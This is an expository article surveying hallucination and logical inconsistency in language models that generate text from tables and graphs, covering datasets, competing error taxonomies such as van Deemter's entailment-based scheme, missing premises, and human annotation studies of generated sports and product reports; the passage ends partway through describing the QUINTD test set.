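# Hallucination and logical inconsistency in language models that generate text from tables and graphs

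## What text generation from tables and graphs involves, and how it goes wrong

Data-to-text generation automatically produces natural-language text from structured input, such as a table, a database record, a time series or a graph. *Large Neural Language Models for Data-to-text Generation* (Dušek, 2022) lists its main uses as reports on subjects like weather and sport, and dialogue systems such as Siri and Alexa. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly used large language models for this task. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word.

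These models write fluently, but their texts can contradict the input, add things that are not in it, leave out what the reader needs, or draw false conclusions from correct figures. Hallucination is the general name for content that the input does not support. It matters more here than in most kinds of writing because people read these texts to learn what is in the data, and often see only the text. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) points out that mistaken statements spoil a document however human-like they look.

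### From a table to a string of characters

The input may be a record, which describes one thing by attributes and values, such as a restaurant's name, price range and area. It may also be a table, which holds many records as rows under shared headings, or a time series, which gives one quantity at successive moments, such as the temperature each hour. Another kind of input is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a property and an object. For example, DBpedia, a database built from the structured parts of Wikipedia, contains the triple (John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot). Triples that share an entity connect to form a graph.

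A small league table will serve as the running example. Five teams have played 20 matches each.

| Team | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 16 | 4 |
| Brook | 12 | 8 |
| Corby | 12 | 8 |
| Dale | 7 | 13 |
| Elm | 3 | 17 |

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the table has to become a string of characters first. This step is linearisation. In CSV, a format with commas between the cells, the result looks like this:

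```
team,wins,losses
Arden,16,4
Brook,12,8
Corby,12,8
Dale,7,13
Elm,3,17
```

Here the 17 in Elm's row is five lines below the heading "losses", and only its position after the second comma connects the two. JSON, another common format, repeats the labels in every row: `{"team": "Elm", "wins": 3, "losses": 17}`. As triples, the same row becomes (Elm, wins, 3) and (Elm, losses, 17). The content is the same in each format, but the model has to recover it differently.

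The length of large tables is also a problem. In *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a template to convert Wikipedia tables into text row by row, then gave the text to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Including the whole table hurt performance badly, partly because the input was too long and partly because most of it was irrelevant. The researchers therefore kept only the columns that the target sentence mentioned, which also gave the model a strong hint about what to write.

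The model then produces text from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the linearised input x and the tokens written so far. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats. The probability of a text y with n tokens is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability a model gives to a text does not measure whether the text is true. In ordinary training on pairs of data and text, the model learns to give high probability to the words that people wrote for the same data, so it can favor a phrase that is common in a certain kind of report but wrong for the case at hand. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) includes a machine-written basketball report that opens with the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets 117–91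 in Salt Lake City. A few sentences later, the report has the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets and a victory secured "in front of their home crowd". The match statistics don't mention a crowd, and Wiseman and colleagues presume that the model produced the phrase simply because it was likely.

Chen and colleagues point to another difficulty, a mismatch between the order of the words and the order of the reasoning. In a sentence that begins "Arden won four more matches than", the right number depends on the rival, whose name comes later. Either Brook or Corby would make the sentence true. If the model had written "five", no team in the table would make it true, since none won 11 matches, and a plain left-to-right generator cannot go back and change the number. Newer models can partly avoid this problem. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes how developers now train reasoning models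 to write intermediate steps before the final answer, so such a model can do the subtraction before it starts the sentence.

### Expressing everything, or choosing

Whether a missing fact counts as an error depends on the task. A text that must express the whole league table is incomplete if it omits any of the ten numbers, but a one-line summary can just say "Arden leads with 16 wins from 20 matches". Researchers have built datasets for both kinds of task and for tasks in between, and five of these datasets appear often in work on hallucination.

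WebNLG is among the stricter datasets, because the system must express every fact in its input and add none. It pairs sets of one to seven DBpedia triples with short texts written by crowdworkers. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 25,298 pairs. *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) reports that other workers had to confirm that each text held "all and only the information from the data". The system's job is to find good words and merge facts into natural sentences, for instance by putting Blaha's birth date, birthplace and occupation into one sentence.

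E2E contains 50,602 instances, each pairing a restaurant record of three to eight attributes with a human-written description. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, showed the writers pictures instead of text and let them skip any value they thought unimportant. In a sample of 50 pairs, 22 percent of the descriptions left something out and 18 percent added something. Much of this is trivial, often just the presence or absence of the word "restaurant". Still, a system trained on these pairs learns from descriptions that routinely add and drop content.

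Each of the more than 120,000 training examples in *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) consists of a Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted and one sentence describing those cells. The median table has 87 cells, of which three are highlighted, so the highlighting largely determines what to write about. Annotators started from real Wikipedia sentences and struck out every phrase that the table did not support. A sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, for example, lost its mention of a German under-23 title. These deletions cut the average sentence from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. Some of that loss reflects loose automatic matching of sentences to tables, but it also suggests how much ordinary human prose says that the accompanying table does not support.

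LogicNLG contains about 37,000 statements on 7,392 Wikipedia tables, and each statement requires an inference over the cells, such as a comparison, a count or a superlative. For example, "Canada obtained the most gold medals" would qualify because its truth depends on every other row, unlike "Canada has got 3 gold medals", which restates a cell.

RotoWire, a set of about 4,900 professionally written basketball reports paired with game statistics, is among the datasets that leave the writer the most freedom. Each game has 628 records on average, and the reports average about 337 words. The writer uses only a fraction of the records, and Wiseman and colleagues distinguish between deciding "what to say" and deciding "how to say it". A system can fail at either one, for example by leaving out who won even though every figure it reports is correct.

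### Five sentences about one table

The league table is small enough to show each kind of error on its own. The sentences below are outputs a model might produce when asked to summarise the season.

| Kind | Sentence | Comparison with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Arden won 16 of its 20 matches and leads the league. | No other team has as many wins. |
| Contradiction | Arden lost five matches. | Arden lost four. |
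| Unsupported addition | Under coach Maria Lind, Arden won 16 matches. | The table contains no coaches. |
| Omission | Brook and Corby won 12 matches each, and Elm won three. | Every figure is right, but the leader is missing. |
| Logical error | Brook finished alone in second place. | Corby has the same 12–8 record. |

Hallucination includes both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions to it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and much of the literature uses the same terms. In its basketball example, giving Houston an 18–4 record when the table has 18–5 is an intrinsic hallucination. Saying that Houston won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, because the claim can't be confirmed or refuted from the table.

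The logical error overlaps with the contradiction, since the table also shows that Brook was not alone in second place (assuming that wins and losses alone decide the ranking). It has its own name because no single cell reveals it. Brook's 12 wins and eight losses are both correct, and the mistake appears only when Brook is compared with Corby. A program that looks up each number in the table would accept the sentence "With 12 wins, Brook finished alone in second place". Some researchers sort errors more finely, by what follows logically from the data.

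A related but milder error is the misleading claim. Onderková counts a claim as misleading if it suggests that only one thing has a property that others share, such as "Alice has two cookies" when Bob also has two. By that standard, "Brook won 12 matches" may be misleading even though it is true.

Additions can be just as hard to spot when they are plausible. In *Semantically Consistent LLM-Based Text Generation (SemLLM)*, Gardent describes a 45-year-old man with a cough and pneumonia, whose record lists "antibiotics" as the treatment. A summary that says he receives amoxicillin reads well, and amoxicillin is an antibiotic, but Gardent marks the summary as incorrect because the record doesn't specify which antibiotic he was given. A doctor who relied on the summary could be wrong about what the patient took.

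All of these judgements concern faithfulness, the agreement of a text with its input, rather than its truth in the world. If Maria Lind really does coach Arden, the sentence about her is true but still an unsupported addition, because the model did not get her name from the table. A faithful text will also repeat a clerk's mistake, such as 16 wins entered for a team that had won 15. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction, using "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. They grant that a true addition can make a text more informative, but report that tolerance for additions in data-to-text work is very low. This low tolerance makes practical sense because anyone with the table can check faithfulness, while checking truth requires other sources, and a user who receives a coach's name cannot tell whether the model remembered it or made it up.

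### From templates to prompted models

The oldest method is to write rules by hand. A classic system first selects the content and then puts it into words, often by filling blanks in fixed sentences such as "[team] won [wins] of its [matches] matches." Its errors come only from mistakes its author made. However, the prose is stiff, and writing new rules for each subject takes a lot of work. The doctoral thesis *Data-to-Text Generation with Neural Language Models* (2024) explains that rules can guarantee accuracy but adapt poorly, while neural models adapt easily but are prone to inaccuracy.

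Around 2017, large sets of data–text pairs made it practical to train neural networks that generated text directly from the input. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) compared 62 systems on the restaurant data, most of them of this kind. On RotoWire, Wiseman and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy by using a second program to extract facts from each generated report and check them against the statistics. About 99 percent of the extracted facts were correct for a simple template system, compared with about 72 percent for the best neural system. Yet the neural system scored more than twice as high on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human-written text. The 99 percent figure somewhat overstates the template system's accuracy, because every template report ended by announcing coming games against the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls, whatever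 the schedule, and the figure evidently barely reflects this.

The WebNLG challenge exposed a second weakness: neural systems can do badly on kinds of entity that were not in their training data. One neural system had the best BLEU score, 60.6, on kinds it had seen in training, but scored only 10.5 on new kinds. A grammar-based system from Universitat Pompeu Fabra dropped only from 40.9 to 35.7 and ranked first on the new kinds. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because its developers had written templates by hand for the properties in the evaluation data as well, while the neural systems were supposed to learn how to express them.

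By 2020 researchers were taking models that had already learned general English, such as GPT-2, and training them further on data–text pairs. Fluency improved sharply, but reasoning over the data lagged behind. Chen and colleagues had graduate students judge samples of the output on LogicNLG, and slightly more than 20 percent of the best model's statements were logically correct. The model handled before-and-after comparisons fairly well but could not do sums or averages at all. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so the figure is dated, but the distinction between restating one cell and reasoning over several is still useful.

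From about 2023, training on pairs of data and text became optional, because a user could paste JSON or CSV into a prompt and ask for a report. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested this with three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, on newly collected data that could not have been in their training data. The texts were fluent and coherent, but more than 80 percent contained at least one error of meaning. Those models have long been superseded, but Onderková (2026) still describes large language models as factually unreliable and inconsistent in their inferences. She reports that high-stakes fields continue to use rules and templates for that reason, though the newest work she cites for this dates from 2023.

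## Defining errors by what follows from the data

The number of faulty texts Kasner and Dušek found depended on what they counted as an error, and other researchers define errors differently. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) compared three classifications, showed that they give different results even for very simple sentences, and proposed a replacement based on logic. His scheme removes some of these differences. Many of the remaining ones concern the background assumptions that a reader may bring to the data.

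### Three ways to sort errors

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, define errors by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. When a text expresses all of its input and nothing else, the text and the input entail each other. If the text does not entail some input fact, that fact is an omission. If the input does not entail the text, the text contains a hallucination. In their example, the input is that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The output does not entail that Blue Spice is a pub, which is an omission, and the input does not entail that you can bring your kids there, which is a hallucination.

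The check for omissions is more informative than the check for hallucinations. Dušek and Kasner compare each input fact separately with the whole text, which identifies the missing facts. They compare the text with all the facts in one step, so a failure there reveals that something is unsupported but not which words are to blame. (A trained NLI classifier makes both judgements.)

Ji and colleagues, who divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones (contradictions) and extrinsic ones (unsupported additions), have no category for omissions.

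Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, sort errors by the kind of wording that is wrong. Their categories, designed for people who mark up machine-written basketball reports by hand, are a wrong number, a wrong name (including places and days of the week), some other wrong word, a context error, a statement that nobody can check in reasonable time, and "other". A context error is a phrase that implies something false because of the surrounding text. In one report on a Memphis Grizzlies win over the Phoenix Suns, the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points" follows praise for a Grizzlies player, which wrongly implies that Thomas, a Suns player, was also on the Grizzlies.

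These categories are easy to use, and Thomson and Reiter dropped more linguistic ones because some annotators struggled with them. However, the category can depend on which correction the annotator has in mind. Suppose a report gives Lou Williams 30 points and six rebounds, but those figures are Solomon Hill's. An annotator can mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. The rule is to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, but two readings can tie. For example, "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if the annotator changes either the player or the team.

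Thomson and Reiter also judge correctness by truth instead of faithfulness to the data. Their annotators mark statements that are untrue in the world, whether or not the data contain them. If a system has no information about future games but correctly guesses the Suns' next opponent, the guess does not count as an error. They think this standard fits what users want. It is also practical, because annotators who know basketball can look things up on the sites they normally use and don't need a separate view of the data for each system under evaluation.

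### One restaurant, four sentences

Van Deemter compares the three classifications on an input with three facts: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian, and its price is low. He works out how each classification would label four possible outputs.

| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an Italian restaurant | Omission | No category | No category |
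| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
| x is a veggie restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | No category |

Dušek and Kasner label the veggie and Norwegian claims the same way, although the input leaves open whether x is vegetarian and rules out that it is Norwegian. Ji and colleagues separate those two claims but give both veggie sentences the same label, even though one expresses the whole input and the other omits the cuisine and price. Van Deemter objects that each classification groups mistakes that carry different risks.

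The last column is the least certain. Van Deemter notes that an annotator could call "veggie" uncheckable or treat "Norwegian" as a wrong name. "Norwegian" also seems to fit the wrong-word category if the restaurant is Italian. Thomson and Reiter judge sentences by whether they are true in the world, so strictly speaking nobody can label the veggie sentences without finding out what the restaurant serves.

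The same distinctions apply to numbers. If the input gives a temperature above 22 °C, then "above 21" leaves out information, "above 23" adds information, "below 25" may or may not be true, and "below 22" is false. Van Deemter expects Thomson and Reiter's scheme to class all four as wrong numbers. That is debatable for "above 21", which is true whenever "above 22" is.

### The synthesis

Van Deemter's own scheme classifies outputs by whether the input entails the output, whether the output entails the input, and whether the input entails that the output is false. He assumes that the input does not contradict itself. These three criteria, with two further splits for odd outputs, give seven classes.

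| Class | Input entails output | Output entails input | Input entails not-output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Well matched | Yes | Yes | No | x is an affordable Italian restaurant |
| 1a. Too weak | Yes | No | No | x is an Italian restaurant |
| 1b. Too weak, tautologous | Yes | No | No | x is Italian or not |
| 2a. Too strong | No | Yes | No | x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant |
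| 2b. Too strong, self-contradictory | No | Yes | Yes | x is a veggie steak restaurant |
| 3a. Independent | No | No | No | x is a veggie restaurant |
| 3b. Contradictory | No | No | Yes | x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant |

Checking whether the input entails the output's negation is mainly useful when neither the input nor the output entails the other, because it separates independent outputs from contradictory ones. In the other cases, the answer is already determined. If the input entailed both the output and its negation, the input would contradict itself, which the scheme excludes. If the output entailed the input and the input entailed the output's negation, the output would entail its own negation, which is possible only if the output contradicts itself.

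Tautologies and self-contradictions need their own classes because, in classical logic, a tautology follows from everything and everything follows from a contradiction. "x is Italian or not" therefore passes any test for hallucination, although it is useless. "x is a veggie steak restaurant" passes the test for omissions because, as a contradiction, it entails every fact in the input, including a price it never mentions. An evaluator who ran only the two checks of Dušek and Kasner would find no omissions in it.

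The sentences "Arden lost five matches" and "Brook finished alone in second place" are both contradictory under this scheme, although the first miscopies a figure from the league table and the second makes a logical error. Anyone who wants to know whether a model fails at copying or at comparing has to record that separately.

### Where entailment is hard to judge

Entailment works best for statements with definite truth conditions, but ordinary reports are full of vague words. For example, it is unclear whether a temperature above 22 °C entails that the day is warm. Van Deemter doubted that the NLI systems of the time could handle such cases. Dušek and Kasner had already met the problem with restaurant prices, where their classifier rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20 but accepted the strange phrase "high restaurant" for a high price range.

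Human annotators also disagree. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, five annotators judged whether a reference entailed each output. They were divided on 29 to 32 percent of the items, and the organisers used the majority vote as the correct answer. The outputs were definitions, translations and paraphrases, so the share may well differ for descriptions of tables. Still, the disagreement suggests that yes-or-no labels leave out a good deal of doubt.

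Sentences also communicate more than they literally state, through implicature and metaphor. A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" for a sunny day is accurate, but a literal comparison would class it as independent of the input because the input doesn't mention walls. Van Deemter proposes interpreting each sentence in its context before testing its logical relation to the data. This would also catch the sentence about Isaiah Thomas, where the fault is in what the sentence implies about his team. But much of the hard work is then in the interpretation, which has to be done before the definition can be applied.

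Some additions are probably true but not certain. Suppose the data record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not the city. The game was almost certainly in Memphis, though the league occasionally stages home games elsewhere. Thomson and Reiter explain that someone who marks whatever is not in the data will always count "The game was played in Memphis" as an error, while someone who marks only untrue statements almost never will. Van Deemter encountered such inferences in a pilot study in which domain experts applied his scheme to commercial advertisements. He also encouraged the experts to overlook claims like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. He acknowledges that this goes beyond his own definition, since the experts are then judging what is likely to be true instead of what follows from the input.

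The classes don't measure how much of a text is wrong. "x is a Norwegian restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" are both contradictory, though only the first omits the price. One false figure puts an otherwise perfect 300-word report in the same class as a report that is wrong throughout, so an evaluator has to split long texts into separate claims before the labels become useful. The classes also don't reflect topic or importance. "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a veggie restaurant" are both independent of the restaurant data. A summary that names amoxicillin where the patient's record has only "antibiotics" is too strong, and so is a restaurant description with an invented adjective, if both are otherwise complete. Van Deemter regards his scheme as the part of an analysis that applies to every subject, and thinks a medical application would have to add its own distinctions.

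Summaries are a more basic problem, because they are supposed to leave things out. "Arden leads with 16 wins from 20 matches" is a good one-line summary of the league table, but it counts as too weak under the scheme. It still makes sense to require that the input entail the summary, but requiring the summary to entail the input needs what van Deemter calls "nontrivial modification". Dušek and Kasner suggest checking only for hallucinations or, if the system has an explicit list of selected facts, running both checks against that list. The full scheme therefore suits WebNLG, where the text must express every triple, much better than RotoWire, where the writer chooses which facts to include.

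Checking only for hallucinations misses omissions, which can mislead even when every sentence is true. If a weather forecast does not mention a hurricane, listeners will conclude that none is coming. Van Deemter suggests borrowing from logics of belief and intention, which can represent what a hearer will infer from an omission or a half-truth. He offers this as a starting point and expects annotators to disagree substantially when they apply such categories.

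### What happened when annotators used the scheme

Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (June 2026), which van Deemter co-supervised, was the first to test a logic-based framework for hallucinations in real data-to-text domains. One of the domains was logic-to-text generation, in which the system puts a formula of mathematical logic into English. The annotators were people and large language models.

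Calò concludes that applying the framework is "feasible, but not straightforward". The human annotators reached low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain. The models showed potential for the task, and using them would make it possible to label far more text than people could.

Low accuracy among people weakens one of the main reasons for having a precise scheme, which was to make human judgements comparable, and it complicates the use of human labels to check the models. It does not refute the definitions, because a person can understand "follows from" and still lose track of which direction to test. It is difficult to tell whether older, looser definitions did any better. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed human evaluations of hallucination and found that some defined it by truth in the world and others by agreement with the input. They also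 found that such evaluations often fail to report the annotation guidelines or how far the annotators agreed.

### Missing premises

Onderková's explanation for many of these disputes is that a conclusion follows only from a complete set of premises, and a table rarely contains them all. Models fill the gaps with assumptions, and so do people, usually without noticing. If the assumptions differ, a model can draw a false conclusion from correct cells, and two careful annotators can disagree about whether it is false.

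Some of the missing premises concern the layout of the table. Onderková examined Wikipedia tables by hand and found columns that mix kilograms, grams and pounds, totals or other odd rows among the ordinary ones, tables with rows and columns swapped, and smaller tables nested inside larger ones. If the league table ended with the row `Total,50,50`, a model could report that Total leads the league with 50 wins. The comparison would be right, since 50 is the largest number in the column, but the report would depend on the false premise that every row describes a team.

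Other premises come from knowledge of the subject. To a meteorologist, "fresh breeze" means a specific range of wind speeds, while to most readers it means a pleasant wind. A low number is good on some rating scales and bad on others. Rules and conventions also change, so a premise that was right for one season can be wrong for the next.

Premises can change how a sentence is classified in van Deemter's scheme. If the input is only Elm's row, with three wins and 17 losses, the output "Elm lost 17 matches" is too weak because it leaves out the wins. But if everyone knows that each team played 20 matches and that no match can end in a draw, the three wins follow from the 17 losses, and input and output are well matched. Van Deemter's examples rest on similar assumptions. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant has a single cuisine, and a veggie steak restaurant is a contradiction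 only if steak has to be meat. The Memphis sentence follows from the data if we add the premise that the Grizzlies play their home games in Memphis. The disagreement is then about whether that premise is acceptable, which is at least a clearer question.

Onderková proposes to measure the problem with a score for the logical grounding of a statement:

LG = e^(−f(A, M)), where A = Σ w(i)

The sum runs over the extra assumptions i needed to make the inference valid, and w(i) is the number of plausible interpretations of each. M is the number of misleading claims, those that present a shared property as unique. The score lies between 0 and 1, and more or vaguer assumptions should lower it.

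Whether "Brook and Corby share second place" is correct depends on how the league ranks teams with equal records. If there are three plausible rules (the teams share the rank, the points difference decides, or the match between them decides), then A = 3 and M = 0. If f were A + M, the score would be e⁻³, or about 0.05. A statement with one missing assumption that has only one plausible interpretation would get about 0.37. These scores seem too low for ordinary sentences, so the choice of f, which Onderková has yet to determine, matters a great deal.

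Onderková's thesis proposal reports mixed first results. She inspected 20 statements from LogicNLG that a program had flagged as containing hidden assumptions. Two did lack a premise, and two made misleading claims. When she instead prompted a language model to find missing assumptions, it flagged 29 percent of the statements, which she considers too high. The argument that premises matter is convincing, but nobody yet knows what share of errors missing premises explain.

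### General definitions of hallucination

Two papers from 2026 define hallucination for language models in general. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors, so a model that admits it is unsure is not hallucinating. They then repeat the question with different wording, instructions or decoding settings. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if any version produces the correct answer, and a "confabulation" if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty.

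Their survey of the field confirms that the term has no settled definition. Among text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a questionnaire, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

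The test can help in choosing a remedy, since Kim and colleagues found that existing methods correct semantic illusions much more easily than confabulations. However, it applies only partly to data-to-text generation. The test needs a question with a known answer, while a league table supports many correct summaries, so an evaluator would have to apply it to one claim at a time. Kim and colleagues also associate confabulation with knowledge that the model lacks or cannot reach, whereas a model that gets Elm's losses wrong has the number in its input. Most importantly, their definition covers only answers already known to be incorrect and does not specify whether "incorrect" means untrue or unsupported by the table.

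Given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a model might answer that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would probably call this a hallucination, but someone who studies factual questions would not. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) therefore ask every evaluator to specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

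For the league table, the natural choice is to make the table the reference world and give it priority over anything the model learned in training. "Arden lost five matches" is then false. "Maria Lind coaches Arden" is unknown, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition, although most data-to-text researchers would call it one. Omissions don't count either, because they assert nothing. An evaluator could count the claim about Lind as a hallucination by adding a rule that everything absent from the table is false, but that rule would also make "Arden has a coach" false. Liu and colleagues accept that evaluators still have to choose how to extract claims, how to treat hedged ones and which source takes priority, and they want those choices stated openly. Doing so would make error rates easier to compare, but evaluators would still have to decide whether a report may include facts from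 outside the data, such as that a Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis.

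## Errors that human annotators found in generated texts

Researchers measure how often these errors occur by asking people to compare generated texts with the data and mark what is wrong. The texts in the main studies came from systems built between 2017 and 2024, so the error rates are historical. Researchers still use this method, and its weaknesses affect newer studies too.

### How annotators mark errors

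An overall accuracy score, such as 3 out of 5, can rank systems but doesn't show which statement is wrong. Many researchers therefore use span annotation, in which a person highlights the faulty stretch of text, called a span, and assigns it to a category. As defined in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), the annotator receives a text, its source data, a list of categories and written guidelines, and returns annotations that each have a start position, an end position, a category and, optionally, a reason. For "Arden lost five matches", an annotator might mark "five", choose "contradictory" and add that the league table lists four losses.

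Annotators usually see a visualisation of the data instead of raw JSON. Their guidelines cover cases that often cause doubt. For example, Kasner and colleagues told annotators to mark a whole fact instead of a single word, to accept both 10.71 °C and 11 °C for the same temperature, and to ignore subjective descriptions such as "a lightweight smartphone".

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between annotators, needs a fixed list of items that both annotators label. Annotators who mark errors in generated text decide for themselves how many spans to mark and where each one begins and ends, so researchers often measure how many characters the spans share.

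Suppose one annotator marks "five" and another marks "lost five matches". The first span has four characters, the second has 17, and they share four. Precision is the share of the first annotator's span that the second also marked, which is 4/4, or 1. Recall is the share of the second annotator's span that the first also marked, which is 4/17, or about 0.24. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.38

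With several spans, precision and recall are averages over the spans. If the annotators had chosen different categories, the strict score would be 0, while the lenient score, which ignores categories, would be 0.38. Another measure, gamma, finds the best pairing of the two annotators' spans and penalises differences in position and category, so spans that are close but do not overlap can still earn some credit. Gamma is undefined for a text in which one annotator finds no errors, so Kasner and colleagues score such texts separately as 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of spans the other annotator marked.

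Annotators usually agree only modestly on which words to mark. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts under their own guidelines, their average F1 was 0.44. In machine translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a span overlap of 0.45 between rounds of human annotation. Annotators can score this low even when they agree about the error. The two in the example above found exactly the same error and scored 0.38, so the exact words marked are a poor guide to what is wrong.

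Span annotation also misses omissions unless annotators mark the input as well, because omitted content has no words in the generated text to highlight.

### Basketball reports by machines and by people

Thomson and Reiter designed their error categories for basketball reports. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) applied them to 90 reports, 30 from each of three now-obsolete neural systems built for the RotoWire data in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

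Three crowdworkers, who all held US bachelor's degrees and had passed a test, checked each report against a basketball statistics website. A curator then kept the errors that at least two of them had found. The procedure costs about $30 for a 300-word report, but it produces a reliable list. The curated list had 1,836 errors. In 796 cases, the three annotators had not agreed exactly on the words and the category, so four people checked those cases again, and at least three of the four confirmed 95 percent of them. Three of the four had also done the original marking, so this check was not fully independent, though they did not see their earlier answers.

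In the same exercise, individual annotators found between 82 and 87 percent of the confirmed errors, while any two of them together found at least 95 percent.

Thomson and colleagues also had annotators check 40 human-written reports from RotoWire. The researchers expected few errors, so they secretly inserted 355 false names, numbers and words to keep the annotators alert. The annotators found 94 percent of these. The table shows the average number of errors per report, excluding the inserted ones.

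| Kind of error | 2017 system | 2019 system | 2020 system | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 10.33 | 7.50 | 4.67 | 0.93 |
| Wrong name | 6.50 | 5.67 | 5.53 | 0.25 |
| Wrong word | 6.30 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| Context error | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Not checkable | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.25 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 24.33 | 18.80 | 16.83 | 4.83 |

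Even the best system made an error about every 18 words. Most of the improvement between 2017 and 2020 came from fewer errors in numbers, while errors in names hardly declined.

The totals understate the gap between machines and people. Annotators could not check two thirds of the statements they marked as errors in the human reports. Thomson and colleagues think this is because the writers had first-hand and historical knowledge that the annotators lacked, but uncheckable statements from neural systems have almost always turned out to be false. Excluding uncheckable statements, human writers made about 1.6 errors per report and the 2020 system made 16.

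The human-written reports still contained more errors than the researchers had expected. One writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and others seem to have copied figures from a neighbouring row or column. Some of the marked errors reflect differences of opinion. For example, one writer called the Indiana Pacers "desperate", which the annotators thought was premature so early in the season. Errors in these reports matter for training as well as for comparison, because systems learn from them.

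Many of the machine errors are logical errors, although the scheme has no category for them. The report on the Memphis Grizzlies' win over the Phoenix Suns describes Marc Gasol as "leading" his team with 18 points. Gasol did score 18, but Mike Conley scored 24. The same report states that the Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in the first half, which the Suns won 52–46. The annotators marked "leading" and "out-scored" as wrong words, the same category as a false "on the road". The table therefore can't show how often the systems failed at comparison and how often they chose a wrong phrase.

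Thomson and colleagues also marked up a machine-written baseball report that contradicts itself. It calls Ryan Zimmerman's winning home run his fourth of the season, then his second, then his fourth again, and then his third, even though this was the first game of the season.

The error counts depend partly on how annotators deal with badly garbled sentences. One report says that a Toronto Raptors player called "Dwyane Dragic", who does not exist, scored 22 points. One annotator took the sentence to be about Goran Dragić, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. Another took it to be about the Raptors' Lou Williams and marked nine. The instructions require annotators to use the reading with the fewest errors, but they can't easily try every reading. Other sentences are too garbled to correct, such as one that gives the Suns a 118–0 record in a playoff series. A difference of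 one or two errors per report between systems therefore means little, but a tenfold difference between systems and people is much too large to result from annotators' choices.

Because these annotators judged truth in the world, a count of everything the data do not support would probably be higher.

### Newly collected data from five public sources

RotoWire has been public since 2017, so a modern language model may have seen its reports in training. To avoid this problem, Kasner and Dušek wrote QUINTD, a program that downloads fresh data from public sources. They used it between November 2023 and January 2024 to build a test set, QUINTD-1, with 100 inputs for each of five tasks: weather forecasts from OpenWeather, phone descriptions from GSMArena, ice hockey reports from a sports data service, captions for health statistics from Our World in Data, and descriptions of entities from Wikidata.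 There are no human-written texts for these inputs.

Kasner and Dušek prompted three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a single paragraph about each input without adding any information. They then hired 100 crowdworkers, who each marked the errors in 20 texts, and also had GPT-4 mark errors in the same texts under similar instructions.

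The scheme sorts errors into four categories: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. In the researchers' example, the data describe a Nokia 3310 phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a 320 × 240 pixel display. The text says that the phone is produced in Finland, which is not checkable, and that its display is 320 × 320, which is incorrect. It also says that the phone is available in black, which is misleading because it comes in blue and grey too. The "other" category covers style, grammar, repetition and irrelevance.

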